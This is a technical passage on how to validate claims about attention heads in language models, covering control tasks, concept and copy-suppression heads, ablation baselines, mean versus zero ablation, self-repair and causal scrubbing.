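On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in selectivity:

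| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

Here too, the choice between a difference and a ratio affects the impression. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for knowledge of geography, uses the difference for classification and a measure called error reduction for numerical predictions:

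$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

For the figures in the table, error reduction is 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the other. The linear probe still scores higher, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of almost six.

Hewitt and Liang's control task changed the labels and retrained the probe, so a high control score reflected what the probe could learn. A control prompt changes the input to a fixed model, so a high score on it reflects what the head already does. Both methods need a control on which the rival explanation can succeed. Memorisation can succeed on Hewitt and Liang's task because each word keeps its label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the method more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word got a new random label, no probe could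 do better than chance on unseen text, and every accurate probe would look selective. Using unrelated text as the control for a head is the equivalent mistake, since almost any head will score lower on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also reports its controls separately, as the rule for heads requires. It trains probes to predict whether copying one of a model's internal states into another run of the model (patching) will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which makes position the only useful clue. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper subtracts each control's AUROC from the probe's. Against the shuffled labels, the difference was positive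 for all 50 probes in the main analysis, with averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models. Averaging the two controls could have hidden a probe that relied only on position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. Its probing method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a random labelling leaves nothing in the model's vectors for a probe to use. But the labels depend on the identity of the word, and a language model's vectors contain plenty of information about that. A control prompt can fail in the same way when it retains something that the head is supposed to detect. For example, the shuffled repeat with token-matched scoring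 still contains the pattern A B … A.

### Real heads that strict controls reject

The best objection to strict controls is that they reject heads that perform the function in a more general way than the researcher expected. A researcher who builds a test from exact copies of tokens assumes that the head compares tokens, but some heads seem to compare meanings or sounds.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. Models split many words into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" might become "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to repeat, an ordinary induction head attends to "w", the next token. A concept induction head attends to "wing", the word's last token, where earlier research suggests that models store the word's meaning.

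To find heads that copy whole words, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens followed by a word appears twice, with the second copy ending after the word's first token. They took each head's output at the position just before this final token, copied it into a prompt whose first half had different tokens, and measured how much more likely the word's second token became. A head that promotes a token two steps ahead is probably carrying the whole word. They scored token-copying heads similarly, using random tokens and measuring the effect on the next token. In all four models, the best heads on one measure were seldom the best on the other.

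Ablation supported the division between concept heads and token-copying heads. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the top concept heads in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token-copying heads ruined nonsense copying and left translation largely intact. The model could copy lists of English words with either set disabled, presumably because both kinds of head can do it. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it sometimes paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

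A search on random tokens would miss many concept heads, because random sequences contain few words for them to copy and the successor score measures attention to the wrong token. Controls can make the problem worse. If a researcher replaces a repeated word with a synonym, a head that works with meanings should still attend to the same position. The difference between positive and control would then be small, and the rule would reject the head because it responds to meaning.

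Luger and colleagues describe an even looser kind of matching in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. They broke the attention score down into interpretable features and found that the head was matching an "ee" sound at the end of a line. It then copies the line break to the output, as in literal induction. Other heads match words across languages, pair opposites, or match "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score in HeadVis counts only exact repeats of tokens, so, as Luger and colleagues note, it doesn't track this fuzzy induction. The heads that matched this way were mostly in the middle layers, while those in early layers often copied literally.

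A rejected head can also belong to the circuit in another role. Xu found that some heads lost their high induction scores during training and became duplicate-token heads, but that the models still needed them for induction.

This is no reason to relax the margin. A concept head that fails a test of exact token matching doesn't match exact tokens, or at least not mainly, so the test correctly rejects that hypothesis. But the head may still do some other kind of induction, and testing for that requires positives and controls that fit the broader hypothesis.

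For the rhyming head, a positive prompt could have one line that ends in "bead" and a later one that ends in "need". In the control, the later line would end in "dead", which shares more letters with "bead" but doesn't rhyme with it. A head that matches sounds should attend to the line break after "bead" only in the positive prompt, while a head that matches spelling should attend to it more in the control. For a concept head, the positive prompt could be a list of French words followed by their English translations in the same order. The control would keep the French list but follow it with translations of other words. If the head still attended to the end of the French word at the same place in the list, it would be matching positions rather than meanings.

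Fitting the controls to the hypothesis could let a researcher keep broadening the hypothesis until a favourite head passed. The rule limits this by requiring new prompts for each new hypothesis and by counting each hypothesis as another test in the correction.

The wording of a negative result matters as well. A head that misses the margin is "not separated" by that test, which is a weaker statement than that the behaviour is absent. The reason may be a high control score, a low positive score or too few prompts. To claim that a difference is small, researchers need an upper bound as well as a lower one:

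$$\bar{d}_{h,f} + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{h,f}}{\sqrt{N_f}} < \delta$$

If an average difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.05, a test of one head gives bounds of about 0.07 and 0.23. With a margin of 0.2, the head has not been shown to separate positives from controls, but the difference may still exceed the margin. With a standard error of 0.01, the upper bound would be 0.17, and researchers could conclude that the difference is below the margin for prompts of that kind. A concept head could have a difference below the margin on random tokens and still be essential for translation.

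## From a head that passes the controls to a circuit

Control prompts show where a head attends and what its attention depends on. They don't show whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to, whether the model depends on the head, or whether the head works through the connections in the proposed circuit. Each of these questions requires a different test, but researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

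### L10H7 and copy suppression

In the corrected ranking for GPT-2 small, L10H7 came sixth, with a successor score of 0.545. It is not an induction head. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that it mainly lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Their example is "All's fair in love and war". After "and", earlier parts of the model predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

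L10H7 compares the model's current prediction with the tokens in the prompt, whereas an induction head compares the current token with the tokens that came before each key. McDougall and colleagues checked this in L10H7's weights, using the vector that produces a token's logit as the query and the early representations of all tokens as keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token itself. The match was much less reliable when the query was also an early representation, so L10H7 is not just a duplicate-token head. The output weights are consistent with this account, since for 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

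This mechanism explains how L10H7 can get a high successor score without matching prefixes itself. On an intact repeat, the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 predict the successor, and L10H7 attends to the token they predict.

It also explains why shuffling need not remove L10H7. In the earlier example, A B C D E followed by D A E C B, a one-token induction head such as L5H5 wrongly predicts E at the second D. By layer 10, the vector there already contains this prediction, so L10H7 should attend to the first E. Its token-matched score may fall somewhat, because heads that need longer matches, such as L5H1, contribute less to the prediction, but it could stay well above the control score. The same reasoning applies to the other families of controls, since L10H7 can attend to the successor wherever the induction heads predict it.

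Researchers could test this by removing the induction heads and scoring L10H7 again. If L10H7 only follows the induction heads' prediction, it should lose most of its attention to the successor, while a head that did its own matching would keep its score. McDougall and colleagues report a similar dependence in the task with Mary and John, where the name movers control the attention of L10H7 and the other negative head.

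They also compared heads from several model families on that task and on repeated random tokens. Among heads that suppressed the correct answer on both, the two effects were strongly correlated. A researcher who used only one of the tasks might have concluded that such a head specialises in names, or in repeated sequences. (They call the behaviour on random tokens "anti-induction", which is a different use of the word from backward copying.)

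### What the head writes

An output test separates L10H7 from an induction head by the sign of the result. Let $o_i$ be the vector that a head adds at position $i$, and $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $t$. If we ignore the normalisation before the final step, the head's direct effect on that logit is $u_t \cdot o_i$. In the notation for shuffled repeats, the average effect on the successor is

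$$W = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s:\,\pi(s)\neq n} u_{x_{\pi(s)+1}} \cdot o_{n+s}$$

An intact repeat is the case where $\pi(s) = s$. A one-token induction head should have a positive $W$ on both kinds of prompt, and L10H7 should have a negative $W$ on both.

Output tests need control prompts too, because a head that raises the logit of every token in the prompt has a positive $W$ without matching anything. The frequency-matched pair distinguishes this head from an induction head. When B no longer follows A, an induction head should stop raising B's logit, while this head should raise it as before.

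*Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses almost the same measure to find training examples that promote induction heads. It adds up a head's direct effect on the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, then estimates which training examples would increase that total. A probe that used only attention did worse. Inserting text that matched the selected examples on properties such as repeated pairs and triples of tokens also did worse. The paper's main experiments judge success by the prefix-matching score. If this comparison did too, measuring a head's output was a better guide to improving its attention than measuring the attention itself. Either way, the result is about how a head forms in training and doesn't show that the finished model needs the head.

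The direct effect also misses heads that work through other heads. A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect on the successor's logit, yet the induction head can't find the successor without it. To detect these contributions, researchers have to change a head's output and see how the rest of the model responds.

### Choosing heads for comparison

Removing almost any head does some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. The programmer who corrected the ranking for GPT-2 small also removed the five top-scoring heads and measured the loss on the second copy of a random sequence. Loss here is the average surprisal of the correct token, so higher is worse. He tried two sets of other heads for comparison:

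| Heads removed | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – |
| Five induction heads, layers 5–7 | 5.31 | 642.7% |
| Early heads, layers 0–2 | 4.67 | 553% |
| Five heads from layers 8, 9 and 11 | 0.91 | 27.7% |

(The early heads' loss is calculated from the percentage.) The intact model gave the correct token a typical probability of 49%, which fell to 0.5% without the induction heads and to 40% without the later heads.

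The early heads are a poor null because induction depends on them. Previous-token heads supply the information that induction heads match, and all later layers use the first layers' output. The 553% shows that a head can be necessary for a behaviour without performing it. It doesn't mean that the early heads do induction, or that the result for the induction heads is an accident.

The later heads have the opposite problem, because all five come after the induction heads. Fewer layers depend on them, so we should expect removing them to do less harm. The programmer also chose them after seeing the result for the early heads. A fairer comparison would use many random sets, each with two heads from layer 5, one from layer 6 and two from layer 7, to match the induction heads.

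*Spectral Probe-Circuits* follows this rule. It compares the effect of removing candidate heads with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. It also removes every head in those layers to get an upper bound on the effect. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing six candidates reduced accuracy on random A B … A sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six random heads reduced it to 10.6%, and removing every head in the candidates' layers reduced it to zero. Removing the candidates therefore lowered accuracy about 2.8 times as much as removing the random heads, though the paper reports about four times.

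The upper bound gives the largest possible drop in accuracy. The six candidates account for 95% of that drop and the random heads for 34%. But an upper bound of zero accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because removing all the attention from several layers would ruin most behaviours.

A group can also pass this test when some of its members contribute little. Three of the six candidates were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those lowered it by at most one point. Ablating all six together supports a claim about the group, but removing them one at a time is necessary to tell them apart.

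### How much random heads vary

Xu repeated the comparison in three larger models. The table gives the accuracy on the same kind of sequence:

| Model | Induction heads removed | Intact | Without them | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The difference is clear in Pythia 1B. It is much smaller in OLMoE, where removing random heads lowered the score by 3.5 points and removing the induction heads lowered it by 4.8. Xu suggests that the layers contain many other heads involved in induction. In OLMo, the intact model gets only 20 of 2,000 sequences right, so the whole effect is a drop from 20 correct answers to one.

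Each figure for random heads comes from a single draw. To see how much that matters, Xu ran the control for a larger set of candidates with eight additional draws. In Pythia 1B, the original draw had raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. The eight new draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Depending on the draw, random heads could therefore look almost as important as the induction heads, or removing them could look like a large improvement. Xu tried several explanations for the original result, but none held up. The paper recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction, but researchers can't recognise an unrepresentative draw if its result looks ordinary, so several draws should be standard.

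Xu also removed the previous-token heads, which reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE, much as removing the induction heads did. That fits the two-head circuit, but it means we can't tell which of the two jobs a head does from the damage to induction alone. The comparison figures here are identical to those in the table, although the previous-token heads are more numerous and mostly in other layers. If Xu reused the earlier draws, they are not matched controls for this test.

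The best-matched comparison in the paper comes from a much smaller model, which learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four candidate heads from its first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four control heads from the same layer left it at 85%. The two removals did similar damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, raising its loss from 1.71 to 1.82 for the candidates and 1.80 for the controls, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy.

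### A hook that removes the wrong thing

An ablation can also go wrong in the code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a mistake found in an audit of existing code for GPT-2 small. Each head in this model produces 64 numbers. The model joins the results of all 12 heads in a layer into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by an output matrix. To remove one head, the code must set its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero afterwards, when each one already combined contributions from every head.

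Suppose two heads produce one number each, 2 and 3, and a matrix outputs their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Removing the first head correctly leaves 0 and 3, so the outputs become 3 and −3. Setting the matrix's first output to zero instead gives 0 and −1. The program runs normally in both cases.

Huang compared the two methods on prompts that give four common words, a full stop and then the first three words again, so that the correct next word is the fourth. Huang scored each of the 144 heads by the drop in that word's log-probability. The two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was in the top five for both. The result was nearly the same in a smaller model, DistilGPT2. The remedy is a software test that checks that the code sets the chosen head's numbers to zero before the multiplication and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

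### Held-out prompts and a thousand random sets

With the corrected method, Huang split 200 prompts in half before measuring any effects, chose the top five heads on the discovery half and tested them on the held-out half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five, which averaged 0.051. No set in either comparison reached 0.412, which gives a p-value of $1/1001$, or about 0.001, for each.

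This result is less impressive than it looks, because Huang chose the heads whose removal did the most damage, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974). Removing the top five heads in a stable ranking will do more damage than removing nearly any other of the about 481 million possible sets of five. The held-out prompts do show that the choice wasn't an accident of sampling. But a comparison with random heads would be more informative for heads chosen by attention, because choosing heads that way doesn't guarantee that removing them does damage.

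The random sets also differ from those in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects over each set, whereas Xu removed a whole set at once. Averaging single removals can't detect heads that do the same job and compensate when one of them is removed.

This may be why the five heads include none of the five well-known induction heads, even though the task is induction. The heads Huang found are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10 and L1H3, in the first two layers, and L11H0, in the last. If one induction head is removed, several others can still continue the sequence, but there may be no replacement for an early head that the whole model depends on. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction, but a researcher who ranked heads by damage without checking their attention scores could easily have made that claim.

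To check whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang also measured their effect on simple addition. In GPT-2 small, subtracting this from the effect on copying left 0.139, so the damage to addition was about two thirds as large as the damage to copying. Tested against random sets of heads, that difference had a p-value of 0.078. In a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. On DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001. The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but poor in GPT-2 small.

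GPT-2 small got every sum in the addition task wrong, a floor effect that meant no ablation could lower its accuracy. It was 99.5% accurate on the copying task, where accuracy can miss a large change. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while no other word exceeds 0.3, the model still chooses correctly, but the log-probability has fallen by 0.81. Huang therefore used log-probability throughout.

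That solves the measurement problem, but the task itself is still a problem. The average log-probability of a correct sum was −7.44, or a probability of about 0.0006. The model already can't add, so a further drop can't reflect damage to that ability. A better comparison would be a task that GPT-2 small does well and that involves no repetition.

### Zero and mean ablation

All the ablations so far set a head's output to zero. Balogh also tried mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of other sentences, and the conclusion changed. The table gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, on sentences with and without a repeated word. The membership heads are the four original candidates for detecting repeated words, including L3H0.

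| Heads removed | Method | Repeated word | No repeated word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four membership heads | Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% | +14.6 |
| Four membership heads | Mean | +9.3% | +13.0% | −3.7 |
| Four induction heads | Zero | +151.5% | +212.2% | −60.8 |
| Four induction heads | Mean | +1.5% | −0.1% | +1.7 |

With zero ablation, the membership heads seem to matter only when a word repeats. With mean ablation, they matter in both kinds of sentence, and slightly more when no word repeats.

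The methods remove different things. A head's output on a prompt $p$ is the sum of its average output $\mu$ and a part that depends on the prompt:

$$o(p) = \mu + \big(o(p) - \mu\big)$$

Mean ablation removes only the variation in a head's output around its mean $\mu$, while zero ablation also removes $\mu$. Later layers were trained with $\mu$ always present, so they can fail when it is removed, even if it contains no information about the prompt.

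Setting the induction heads' output to zero roughly tripled perplexity on sentences where no content word repeated and the heads had little to continue. Mean ablation had almost no effect on the same sentences, so the damage must have come mostly from losing the constant part of that output. Induction heads could still be important, since a short sentence gives them little to do even when one word repeats. Mean ablation should do much more harm on a long repeated sequence.

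Balogh prefers mean ablation and concludes that the membership heads also contribute to other processing. This is reasonable, but the difference of −3.7 is weak evidence that they matter more when nothing repeats. Random heads from the same layers gave an average difference of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7 over ten draws. Under zero ablation, the random heads varied too much between draws to be a usable baseline. Huang's results may have the same problem, because the candidates were mostly early heads and Huang did not run a mean ablation.

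Balogh also found that mean ablation of L3H0 alone changed perplexity by half a percent or less, and took this as support for reclassifying the head as a general prefix-attention head. But ablating a duplicate-token head could have just as little effect if L0H1 and L0H5 supplied the same information, so this result doesn't settle the dispute about L3H0.

Mean ablation has a weakness too, because the average depends on the sentences used to calculate it. If half of them contain a repeated word, the average includes part of the signal that the ablation should remove. Matched control prompts offer a more precise replacement. Researchers could record the head's output on a prompt in which a new token replaces the final A, then substitute it at the same position when the model runs on the original prompt. This removes the head's response to the match while keeping most of the rest of its output.

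### Heads that cover for one another

Ablation can also underestimate a head's effect. In the task with Mary and John, suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference in Mary's favour and L10H7, which suppresses their prediction, subtracts 1. Removing the name movers takes away their 3, but L10H7 then has nothing to suppress, so the logit difference falls by only 2. Researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after removing three name movers to L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10. Backup heads also contribute by attending more to Mary once the name movers no longer predict her, and then copying the name themselves.

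Heads can also do the same work in the intact model. When Xu removed the four heads in his small retrieval model one at a time, accuracy fell by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points. These drops add up to 37 points, but removing all four together lowered accuracy by 69. A researcher who tested only single heads would have dismissed at least two of the four.

Other heads can also take over during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* changed the training data to strengthen or weaken an induction head and checked every head in the model. In the 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, scores changed by about 0.1 at most, usually in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter version, some induction heads weakened while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26. If the other heads did compensate, a behaviour that survives the loss of one head may still depend on the same mechanism.

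Sabry and Belz show that the amount of induction attention in a model is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. Adding short repeated sequences to the training data reliably increased induction activity in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, but hardly changed their average scores on standard tests with a few worked examples in each prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with the added sequences scored 24.3, and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list, the natural-text model did best.

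Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. This hurt performance more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. They infer that those models concentrate induction in fewer heads, while the altered models spread it over more heads. The experiment tests whether the heads are necessary for learning from examples in the prompt, which is a broader ability than continuing a random sequence.

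They say they removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, but their models have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer, and 2% of 24 is less than half a head. They presumably removed one head from each layer, which would be 4% to 8% of the model's heads.

### Does the result transfer?

A head that the model needs on random tokens may not matter on ordinary text, so researchers should repeat the ablation on other material. Xu found four induction heads in OLMoE using random sequences, then removed them while the model read web text and measured accuracy at positions where the correct token had appeared earlier. Removing them had 7.5 times the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, compared with only 1.4 times on random sequences. The evidence from ordinary text is therefore stronger in this case. It shows that the model needs these heads to predict repeated tokens in general, which includes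 more than induction.

Whole circuits can transfer too, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words within a single model. Transfer between separately trained models is harder to interpret. Xu trained the small retrieval model several times from different random seeds. Removing the four first-layer heads found in one model also reduced another's accuracy from 53% to 25%, and Xu concludes that both models use those heads. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so if the seeds also set the starting weights, head 14 in one model has no particular relation to head 14 in the other. The random heads tested in the second model came from its last two layers, so this comparison doesn't rule out that removing any four first-layer heads would have done similar damage.

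### Testing the whole explanation

An ablation removes what a hypothesis considers important and checks whether performance suffers. The reverse test keeps only what the hypothesis considers important and checks whether performance survives. McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the divergence in this test and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution, the share explained is

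$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

On a large sample of web text, this came to 76.9%. This result is strong evidence about L10H7's attention and output together, on ordinary text as well as in a special task. But it covers one head and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the prediction that L10H7 suppresses.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022 and applied to induction heads, extends this idea to a whole circuit. Researchers first state a hypothesis about which information each part of the circuit uses. They then replace each part's input with one from another prompt that agrees on that information but may differ in every other way. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

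For the minimal induction circuit, the test would go roughly as follows:

1. The hypothesis is that, in the prompt A B … A, the induction head finds B because a previous-token head has marked it as "preceded by A".
2. Replace the previous-token head's output at B with its output from another prompt, at a token that also follows an A. The induction head should still attend to B.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from unrelated prompts. The model should still predict B.

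A common way to score the result is the share of the loss that the hypothesis recovers:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the predictions come from an unrelated prompt. If these losses were 3, 4 and 8, the hypothesis would recover $(8-4)/(8-3)$, or 80%.

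This is a much harder test than a successor score or an ablation. In the earlier test that Scherlis reported, exact one-token and two-token matching left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a two-layer model. A head could pass every prompt control, raise the right logit and prove necessary, and the textbook circuit could still leave that much of its behaviour unexplained.

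But a high score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is complete, because errors can cancel. Suppose a hypothesis leaves out two heads: an induction head that raises the successor's logit by 1, and L10H7, which lowers it by 1. Scrubbing both would leave the logit unchanged, and the loss might barely change. Scrubbing each separately would reveal the omission.
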